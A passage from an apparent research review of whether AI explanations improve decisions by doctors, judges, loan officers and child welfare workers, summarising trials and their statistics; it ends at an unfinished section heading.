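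The participants also had little to lose. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and none from people doing their normal jobs. Participants earned more for better performance in 141 of them and did not in 88, and the papers gave no information about the other 141. We can't be sure that professionals would get more out of explanations. They might, because someone who earns the same for a careless answer has little reason to study an explanation, but in Johnson's bone disease experiment, people with more at stake made more mistakes when the model was wrong.

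## Do explanations help doctors?

Explanations should be more likely to help doctors than many of the online workers behind the pooled averages, because doctors know the task they are judging. But there are few good experiments with doctors. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They excluded another 90 papers because no health professional had assessed the explanations. They call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, regardless of its design.

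### Skin lesions

A dermatologist looking at a magnified image of a dark spot has to decide whether it is melanoma or a harmless mole. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to make this decision for 16 images each. At first they saw each image with only the AI's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with an added explanation, which described the visual signs that dermatologists look for and marked the relevant regions. The AI had learned to give these explanations from images that dermatologists had annotated with their reasons.

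The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas a doctor catches and the share of harmless moles she correctly clears. It rose from 79.9% with AI-only support to 82.7% with explanations, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.013). On 16 images, 2.8 points is a little less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues report an effect size of 0.29, but they divided the average change by how much the change varied between doctors, so it isn't comparable with Haag's average of 0.09.

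The study's main weakness is that everyone saw the explanations on their second look at the images. A dermatologist who returns to a difficult lesion may notice something she missed before, even without an explanation. Separating the effect of the explanations from that of a second look would have required a group that looked at the images twice with only the AI's diagnosis.

The eye-tracking data suggest that doctors didn't accept the AI's answers without thought. Their eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

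### Brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), tested a more common kind of explanation, the heat map, with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in residency training. Each read MRI scans of up to 25 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor, and judged whether the tumor was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. The surgeons answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's grade, and once more after seeing a heat map, which colored the regions that had most influenced the AI's grade.

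The average surgeon was right on 82.5% of scans when working alone, 87.7% with the AI but no map, and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Each scan counted for 4 percentage points, so the map added about one right answer for every five surgeons. Surgeons using the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone, which got 88% right.

The averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. The table covers all 759 decisions, including those of six surgeons who dropped out.

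| Right answers | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 576 | 50 |
| After seeing the AI's grade | 612 | 42 |
| After seeing the color map too | 616 | 43 |

After seeing the AI's grade, surgeons corrected 36 mistakes and made eight new ones. The map then changed only 13 decisions, nine of them for the better. Before the map appeared, the surgeon and the AI were both wrong in 47 decisions, and surgeons corrected three of these after seeing it. In two other decisions, a surgeon who had rightly disagreed with the AI switched to its grade after seeing the map.

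Jin and colleagues blame the content of the maps, which gave no explicit reasons, no context and no description of clinical features. The maps are unlikely to have misrepresented the model, because the team had compared 16 methods and chosen the one that best reflected how the model worked. The six neurosurgeons surveyed earlier for *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) expected a map to pick out the features inside the tumor that distinguish one grade from another. A map that highlights the whole tumor confirms that the model used the right part of the image, but the surgeon has already examined that part.

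Surgeons also rated how closely each map matched their own judgment, on a scale from 0 to 10. One map scored 6.65 although the AI had graded the tumor wrongly, and another scored 3.13 although the AI was right. These two examples from the paper are not a typical pair, but they show how a surgeon could go wrong by trusting the AI whenever its map looked sensible.

Two-thirds of the surgeons wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they asked more often when they disagreed with the AI. Showing explanations only on request might be efficient, but a surgeon who asks only when she disagrees will never see one when she and the AI have made the same mistake.

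The dermatologists' result is more encouraging than the neurosurgeons', and Ud Din and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or named concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Highlighting was associated mainly with better opinions of the system.

### Reasons in words

A language model can supply the reasons and clinical descriptions that the neurosurgeons' maps lacked. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist wrote a diagnosis for 20 real patients from a short description and one or more CT or MRI images. The researchers took the cases from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*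 and left out those they considered too easy or too hard.

One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. One saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

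| | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

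The last column gives ranges because the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses somewhat less often when the accompanying text was correct. When the diagnosis was wrong, the step-by-step reasoning was never correct.

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is the largest benefit from adding an explanation to AI advice in any of these studies with doctors. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

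The figures don't really support that conclusion. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw only the diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses more often, but did so 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time when it was faulty. If they had been checking the steps, we would expect faulty reasoning to make them more hesitant.

The groups also got advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. Suppose radiologists get 90% of cases right when GPT-4 is right and 30% when it is wrong. One more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 then raises their accuracy by

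$$\frac{0.9 - 0.3}{20} = 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

even if they never read the reasoning. On these assumptions, better advice accounts for about two-fifths of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists got 78% right without AI, 90% with a bare diagnosis, 94% with reasoning and 96% with the ranked list, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. This check leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. It does suggest that the ranked list did badly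 overall partly because GPT-4 so often put the wrong diagnosis first.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities may stop a doctor from thinking of others because it looks complete.

The radiologists rated the three kinds of support about equally helpful, so their ratings gave no hint of whatever difference there was.

### Insulin doses and shuffled reasons

An insulin dose is a number, so researchers can measure how far off a doctor's choice is. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinicians 40 records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and compared the doses they chose with those recommended by a panel of three specialists. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation,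 with at least a week between rounds.

The explanations used a method related to SHAP that assigns contributions to pairs of features as well as to single features. For example, a rise in blood glucose after a cut in insulin can be more informative than either fact alone.

| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
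| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Neither step alone reduced the error significantly, but the two together did. The improvement was mostly among the four junior clinicians. The study had only eight participants, so it would be rated at high risk of bias under Ud Din and colleagues' rule. It also has the same order problem as the dermatology study, because everyone saw the explanations last.

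Explanations raised clinicians' confidence by 0.70 points, slightly more than the AI's dose had, but their effect on the accuracy of the dose was too small to distinguish from chance. A clinician who becomes much surer of a dose that is hardly better may be slower to reconsider it when the patient's glucose doesn't respond.

The study also tested deliberately bad explanations. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features' contributions so that the explanations showed the wrong effects, and experts checked that none of the results was medically plausible. The AI's doses stayed the same, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. With the shuffled explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior doctors.

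So the content of an explanation matters. If merely having an explanation had reassured the clinicians, nonsensical explanations would have worked as well as sensible ones. But the benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from worse doses and how much from lower confidence, which is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation.

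There is also some doubt about what the good explanations described. Three specialists had reviewed early versions, and the engineers turned their objections into constraints on the explanation method. One patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. The specialists objected that it should not, and according to the final version, it raised the dose.

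But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the model. If the model did treat the combination as a reason to give less insulin, the constraints removed the evidence of a dangerous mistake. He and colleagues report that the share of explanation items with the right feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. However, the specialists were judging whether the explanations agreed with medical knowledge, which is weak evidence of faithfulness to the model.

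### A deliberately biased model

The shuffling test left the advice unchanged but gave bad reasons for it. An older experiment, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), instead gave clinicians bad advice to see whether explanations would help them notice it.

Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from an ordinary model. Others were systematically biased, as they would be if a model diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every elderly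 patient.

Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw the ordinary model's predictions and explanations. That gain includes the effect of the predictions. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

This was an important result in 2023, because many people hoped that a doctor who could see a model's reasons would notice when they were bad. But the explanations were highlighted images, and later work suggests that highlighting is the weakest kind of explanation. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were likewise no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong answers when it gave its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. That experiment is not a replication, though, since GPT-4 made its own mistakes and gave its reasons in words.

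### Should validation replace explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argued that doctors should not rely on explanations of single cases. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but the doctor has to guess which features in those parts mattered. She will tend to assume they were the ones she would have looked for, so the map can reassure her even when the model is wrong.

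They recommend thorough validation instead, which means measuring how well a model performs on patients who weren't in its training data, including patients from other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults across many cases, but warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

Several of the later results support them. Chanda and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on test images from its original source and 76.9% on images from elsewhere. A dermatologist could not learn about this drop from the explanation of a single lesion. Jin and colleagues' neurosurgeons rated their trust in the AI at 5.3 out of 10 before they knew anything about it, 6.7 after they saw its test results, and 6.6 after 25 cases with explanations. They may have learned most of what they wanted to know from the test results.

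The best counterexample is Caruana's pneumonia model. People who read the model noticed its rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, which validation on records from the same hospitals would have missed. A trial in which the model decided who went home might also have revealed the problem, but only through patients' deaths. This supports reading the whole model before anyone uses it, which Ghassemi and colleagues could accept, but it does little to justify showing doctors a heat map with every scan.

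Another reply, based on Rudin's position, is that Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies mainly to explanations added to a black box afterwards. A doctor who adds up five points on a short scoring sheet doesn't have to guess what the model found, though she still needs to know how often the sheet is right.

A validation study can also test a model without any doctors using it. Jin and colleagues describe four phases of testing, based on drug trials. In phase I, researchers test the model alone on new data. In phase II, doctors use it on simulated tasks, as they did in all the experiments described here. Phase III is a randomized trial with real patients, and phase IV is monitoring after the system is in use. A model can do well in phase I and still mislead doctors, as the neurosurgeons' eight new mistakes show.

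From phase II onwards, researchers test the model and its display together. They can compare one display with another, which makes explanations part of what they validate. Ghassemi and colleagues are right that an explanation can't make up for missing evidence about a model's accuracy. But if a trial showed that doctors treated patients better with a particular explanation on the screen, a hospital would have the same kind of reason to use that explanation as it has to use a drug.

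### When the AI alone does better

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, describe two earlier trials with similar results. In one, 50 physicians with access to a language model diagnosed cases no better than physicians using conventional references, although the model alone did better. In the other, the model improved physicians' treatment decisions, but the physicians still did not outperform it.

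If accuracy on these cases were all that mattered, doctors should accept the AI's answer, and an explanation would only need to persuade them to do so. Using explanations this way would be dangerous, because a fluent explanation can also persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

Doctors still know things that the AI doesn't. In the neurosurgery study, surgeons who accepted every grade from the AI would have been right in 670 of 759 decisions, or 88.3%. But in 50 of the AI's 89 errors, the surgeon's own first answer was right. A surgeon who always knew whether to believe the AI or their own first answer would have been right in 720, or 94.9%. An explanation could be worth having if it helped surgeons find some of those 50 cases. The color maps didn't, and surgeons who saw them were right in fewer of the 89 cases than they had been on their own.

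The AI's solo scores may also overstate its ability, because someone prepares the case for it. In Goh and colleagues' trial, 50 physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain, looked at a heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions. They could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. The version they used took only text, so the researchers wrote out the case for it, including that the tracing showed an abnormality. Some of the doctors seem to have missed this subtle abnormality. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains why the advice helped, because the patient would have fallen into the same risk category without the abnormality. In a clinic, though, somebody would have to notice the abnormality before a text-only model could use it.

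After physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their average scores rose from 47% to 65% if the video showed a white man, and from 63% to 80% if it showed a Black woman. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone. GPT-4's advice included its reasons, and the trial didn't test the answers without them.

On the last two questions, the physicians could query GPT-4 themselves. Some asked for the evidence for a treatment, and others asked why a drug they had in mind was not the right choice. They were using the model to test their own ideas. A fixed explanation can help with that only if its designer guessed what the doctor would be thinking. Afterwards, physicians asked for citations they could check.

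The right answer to the trial's first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians chose it at first, while 62% preferred a low dose and an urgent stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 gave the right advice during the trial, but versions of ChatGPT from May 2024 sometimes recommended the stress test when Goh and colleagues tried the same case on them. If GPT-4 had done so during the trial, most of the physicians would have read an argument for the wrong answer they had already chosen.

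## What is known about judges, loan officers and child welfare workers?

Field trials in courts and child welfare agencies have an advantage over experiments with online workers because they study professionals deciding real cases. But the main trials compare decision-makers who see a recommendation with those who see none, and don't test the effect of adding an explanation. They can therefore show whether advice is useful, but give only indirect evidence about whether an explanation would make it more useful.

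### From nine facts to a bail recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for decisions about release and bail shortly after an arrest. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score two risks from 1 to 6, that of missing a court date and that of a new arrest. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

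A second formula, which differs between jurisdictions, turns the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. It accounts for local resources and how much risk local officials will accept. Suppose a defendant scores 4 on both scales. A county that sends reminders about court dates might recommend release, while a county that doesn't might recommend cash bail. The defendant's record explains the scores, but a judge also needs to know the county's formula to understand why those scores led to cash bail.

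The judge receives a printout with the scores, the nine facts, the events behind them and the recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the PSA's developers seem to have rounded its weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The tool is therefore close to the short, readable kind of model that Rudin recommends. The printout gives the judge much of the material for an explanation along with the advice, and the trials compare giving judges all of this with giving them none of it.

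### How a court or a bank can test advice

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't count all its loan officers' mistakes. Courts have the same difficulty with defendants they keep in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to avoid this problem in trials that randomize which cases come with advice. The following example applies it to an invented bank with 1,000 applications in each group.

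| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 600 | 620 |
| Loans in default | 100 | 80 |
| Applications refused | 300 | 300 |

Because applications were chosen at random to come with advice, the groups with and without it should contain about the same number of good payers. Per thousand applications, officers with advice lent to 20 more good payers, so they must have refused about 20 fewer, and they also made 20 fewer bad loans. The advice therefore prevented about 40 mistakes per thousand applications, although the bank still doesn't know how many good payers it refuses in total.

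If a wrongful refusal is *ℓ* times as costly as a bad loan, the change in the cost of mistakes is

$$(b_1 - b_0) + \ell\,(g_0 - g_1)$$

where *b* is the share of all applications that became bad loans, *g* is the share that became repaid loans, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without advice. With the costs used earlier, $10,000 for a bad loan and $2,000 for a wrongful refusal, *ℓ* is 0.2. The result is −0.024, which is equivalent to 24 fewer bad loans per thousand applications, or $240,000.

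The method assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the decision to lend. If officers also used the advice to set interest rates, some borrowers might default because of a higher rate, and the comparison would be invalid.

Comparing people with the AI alone is harder, because loan officers refuse some applicants the AI would have accepted, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results for the AI that are consistent with the data.

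### One judge in Dane County

The trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), only one judge took part, and that judge saw the PSA in even-numbered cases but not odd-numbered ones. The table covers the 1,891 first arrests in the interim data.

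| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and PSA both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge for release, PSA for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge for cash bail, PSA for release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 24.5% when the judge could, so the PSA seems to have changed roughly six decisions in a hundred. Most of the time that the judge agreed with the PSA, they would have done so without seeing it. The PSA had almost no effect on how often the judge imposed cash bail, which was about a quarter of cases in both groups.

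Ben-Michael and colleagues counted release as a mistake if the defendant then missed a court date or committed a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well after release. Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The judge did about equally well with and without the PSA's advice, and there was no sign that the advice alone would have done better. Following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed and, for violent crime, more mistakes overall.

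How strongly the data favor the judge depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Someone who considers the violent crime ten times as bad as the unnecessary bail can't choose between the judge and the PSA alone on this evidence. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

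The best rule found in the analysis was to show the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This would have prevented about one mistake per hundred cases compared with never showing the PSA.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same inputs as the PSA, and it did no better. Its answers, like the PSA's, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions. The researchers asked it to explain each answer in detail but evaluated only the answers, so this part of the work doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped a judge. Newer models, or one that could read the whole case file, might do better.

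The result with a single judge may not apply to others. Raji and Liu add that the trial's design could have affected how the judge used the PSA. People who have advice for only half their cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. In the simplest version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge starts to follow advice once she receives it in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides advice in half the cases will find no effect, although providing it in every case would have a large one.

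She might also respond less to the tool if it labels too many people high risk, or if she sees it make mistakes. Raji and Liu explore these possibilities with mathematical models and simulations, so they don't establish that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways. Researchers could find out with a trial that gives different judges the advice in different shares of their cases.

### Harsher judges in Utah

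A larger trial, of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, also gave judges the PSA for randomly chosen defendants. Utah judges make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They see the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal records they look up online and, for some defendants, the PSA.

In Utah the judges were much harsher than the PSA, unlike in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the PSA was harsher than the judge. In 52.7% of the Utah cases in which judges could not see the PSA, they imposed cash bail although it would have recommended release. This share fell to 46.1% when judges could see the PSA. Judges were more lenient than the PSA in a few other cases, so in total they departed from its recommendation about 58% of the time without seeing it and 52% of the time when they saw it. In both trials, the advice moved decisions about six percentage points toward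 the PSA's recommendation.

The judges may have had good reasons for some of these disagreements. In cases where judges didn't see the PSA but it would have recommended release, 9.8% of the defendants they released had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. The officer's statement could have alerted judges to risks that the PSA doesn't include. But defendants with the same recommendation can have different risk scores, and cash bail might itself lead to new crimes, for example if a defendant loses his job while in jail. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw figures can't show which decisions were correct.

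They also question whether risk is the right thing to predict. Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if the judge releases them without bail, while cash bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10% and leave the second's at 40%. They could have identical risk scores, and the judge couldn't learn from even a perfect explanation of those scores that bail would make no difference to the second defendant's risk.

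Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would account for what happens under each possible decision and could separate defendants whose crimes bail would prevent from those who would reoffend either way and those whom bail would make worse. The paper provides a framework for evaluating decisions but doesn't build a score for courts to use. The Dane County results don't distinguish these groups, because they count cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave after release, even if bail would do no good.

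### Other evidence on judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Laboratory experiments have had similar results. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, algorithmic advice led people to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, by Green and Chen, people predicted more accurately with advice but did worse than the algorithm.

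The review also covers a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which Viljoen and colleagues found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). In a court that jails 40% of defendants, that would mean a substantial fall, to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Such studies often compare a court before and after it introduces a tool, so a new bail policy in the same year could produce the same fall. The Dane County trial avoids this problem, and it found almost no change in the use of cash bail.

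Designers may learn more from why judges overrule advice than from the averages. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of misbehavior.

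Both groups used facts outside the score, but only the better judges chose facts that mattered. The other judges might gain more from learning that an out-of-state address is a poor predictor than from an explanation of the defendant's score. This finding is only suggestive because the sample was small, at 62 judges.

Other judges misjudge facts the algorithm does use. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge was serious. Showing the defendant's record beside the charge might help correct this, but none of the court trials has tested such a display.

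Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of Virginia's sentencing recommendations on judges fell over time, which suggests that judges there don't rely more on advice as they get used to it. They also found that judges departed from the recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Discretion lets judges use what they know about a case, but it can also let prejudice affect the sentence.

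### A bare score in Colorado

The most encouraging trial tested a tool that gives no reasons. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child welfare workers in a large Colorado county who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about six meet each weekday morning, have only minutes for each family, and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. The teams' tool, like the one Zytek's screeners used, gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home.

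The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Whether the team could see a family's scores was random, and a family normally stayed in the same group if it was reported again. This let the researchers compare families for whom the tool was always available with families for whom it never was. The same workers handled both groups, so what they learned from the scores could have affected their decisions about families whose scores they couldn't see, but Grimon and Mills found no sign of this.

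The model uses several hundred features, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. Workers could have looked up nearly all of this themselves, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would have learned almost nothing from the score. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, even though nobody monitored whether they did, which is good evidence that the tool was usable. The screen also showed the probability of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores.

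Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index that combined several kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries. In the January 2025 draft, the index was 0.061 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. For comparison, among children whose teams couldn't see it, the index was 0.34 standard deviations higher for those who went into foster care during the trial than for those who didn't. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

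This estimate is fairly uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to just below zero. It comes from the 3,431 children reported in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned to limit the analysis to these children, though they report similar results for the full sample. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of abuse, because families might avoid hospitals for fear of another report. But access to the score had no effect on visits for cancer or COVID-19, or on the total number of visits.

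With the tool, the teams investigated more of the children at greater risk of harm, whatever their scores were. A study that measured only agreement with the model could have missed this benefit.

Grimon and Mills explain the result with a simple model in which a worker has a noisy impression *m* of a child's true risk. She gets the best estimate by combining it with the average risk *α* of all children:

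$$\text{estimated risk} = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{variance of true risk}}{\text{variance of true risk} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

Suppose the average risk is 10 and the worker's impression of one child is 20. If half the variation in her impressions is noise, *γ* is 0.5 and her best estimate is 15. If the tool reduces the noise and raises *γ* to 0.8, her estimate rises to 18. Noise makes it reasonable to treat a child in danger as closer to average, so reducing the noise helps even if the worker never follows the tool's score directly.

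The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, workers paid more attention to all the children in the report, to which adult had custody, and to what was new in the caller's account. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could think more about the new allegation.

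The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children, but with it, the rates were similar. Black children made up only 3.6% of the sample, or about 170 children, and race was missing for 29%, so this result needs confirmation elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone. This would be complementary performance in a real agency, but it is the least certain of their findings. The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if it had, and their estimates for child harm are imprecise.

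### Can advice be useful without an explanation?

If the Colorado result is right, a score without an explanation can improve decisions. But the workers had helped design the tool, had practiced on examples before the trial, and knew which kinds of information the model used and which it left out. Knowing that the model didn't use the new allegation helped them see where their own judgment was most needed and avoid counting the family's history twice.

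Adding feature contributions to each score might have been counterproductive. The workers seem to have benefited from thinking more about the family's present situation, and nearly all the contributions would have concerned its past, since that is what the model uses. But a short list of the most important past events might have saved the workers even more time. We can't tell from the trial, because nobody in it saw the score with reasons.

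The Colorado tool saves more work than the PSA, which may be why it helped and the PSA didn't. A judge can take in nine facts from a criminal record fairly quickly, but a team with a few minutes can't absorb hundreds of details about a family. Differences in accuracy probably don't explain the results. The Colorado model reached 0.76 on a common measure, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't (guessing gives 0.5). A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The trials also differed in their outcomes, institutions and number of participants, so the work saved is only one possible reason.

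Workers also receive scores that are wrong because of technical faults. Grimon and Mills cite a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's glitches. Workers don't need an explanation to catch an error if they can catch it by comparing the score with what they already know about the family.

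A direct test of explanations would need a third group, so that some decision-makers get no advice, some get a recommendation and some get the same recommendation with reasons. It would also have to be very large. If people make mistakes in 30% of cases and reasons prevent one mistake per hundred cases, about the average gain in Haag's meta-analysis, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

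$$\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

cases in each group. Even that assumes the researchers can see every mistake, which they can't in courts or banks. The Utah trial had fewer than 10,000 cases in all.

A large lender could handle enough applications for such a trial. It would need its own results because a loan officer with several days and a full credit file may respond to advice quite differently from a judge or a team of social workers. The lender could start by testing officers on closed files, showing them the AI's recommendations with and without reasons, to rule out displays that make officers more likely to accept bad recommendations.

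## When do explanations make decisions worse, and what helps instead?

An explanation can make a loan officer more confident in a decision without improving it. It can also lead her to accept a bad recommendation or change how much weight she gives to facts in the file. Researchers have observed all three effects in experiments outside medicine, and they have tested several other ways to help people use an AI system's advice.

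### Surer but no more accurate

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven people each solved up to 16 puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered each puzzle first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a paragraph from a language model.

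| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became much more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation then made them slightly more confident without improving their accuracy. Some of that added confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, but the clinicians who chose insulin doses in He and colleagues' study also became more confident without clearly becoming more accurate.

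In a follow-up study with 100 people, the AI was wrong on 40% of the puzzles. When it was wrong, people who saw a language model's reasons for its answer found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The differences among the groups were not quite statistically significant, and these two groups got their advice from different models. But written reasons did help in the same researchers' experiment with law school admission questions, perhaps because people could check the reasons.

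### Persuasion without better decisions

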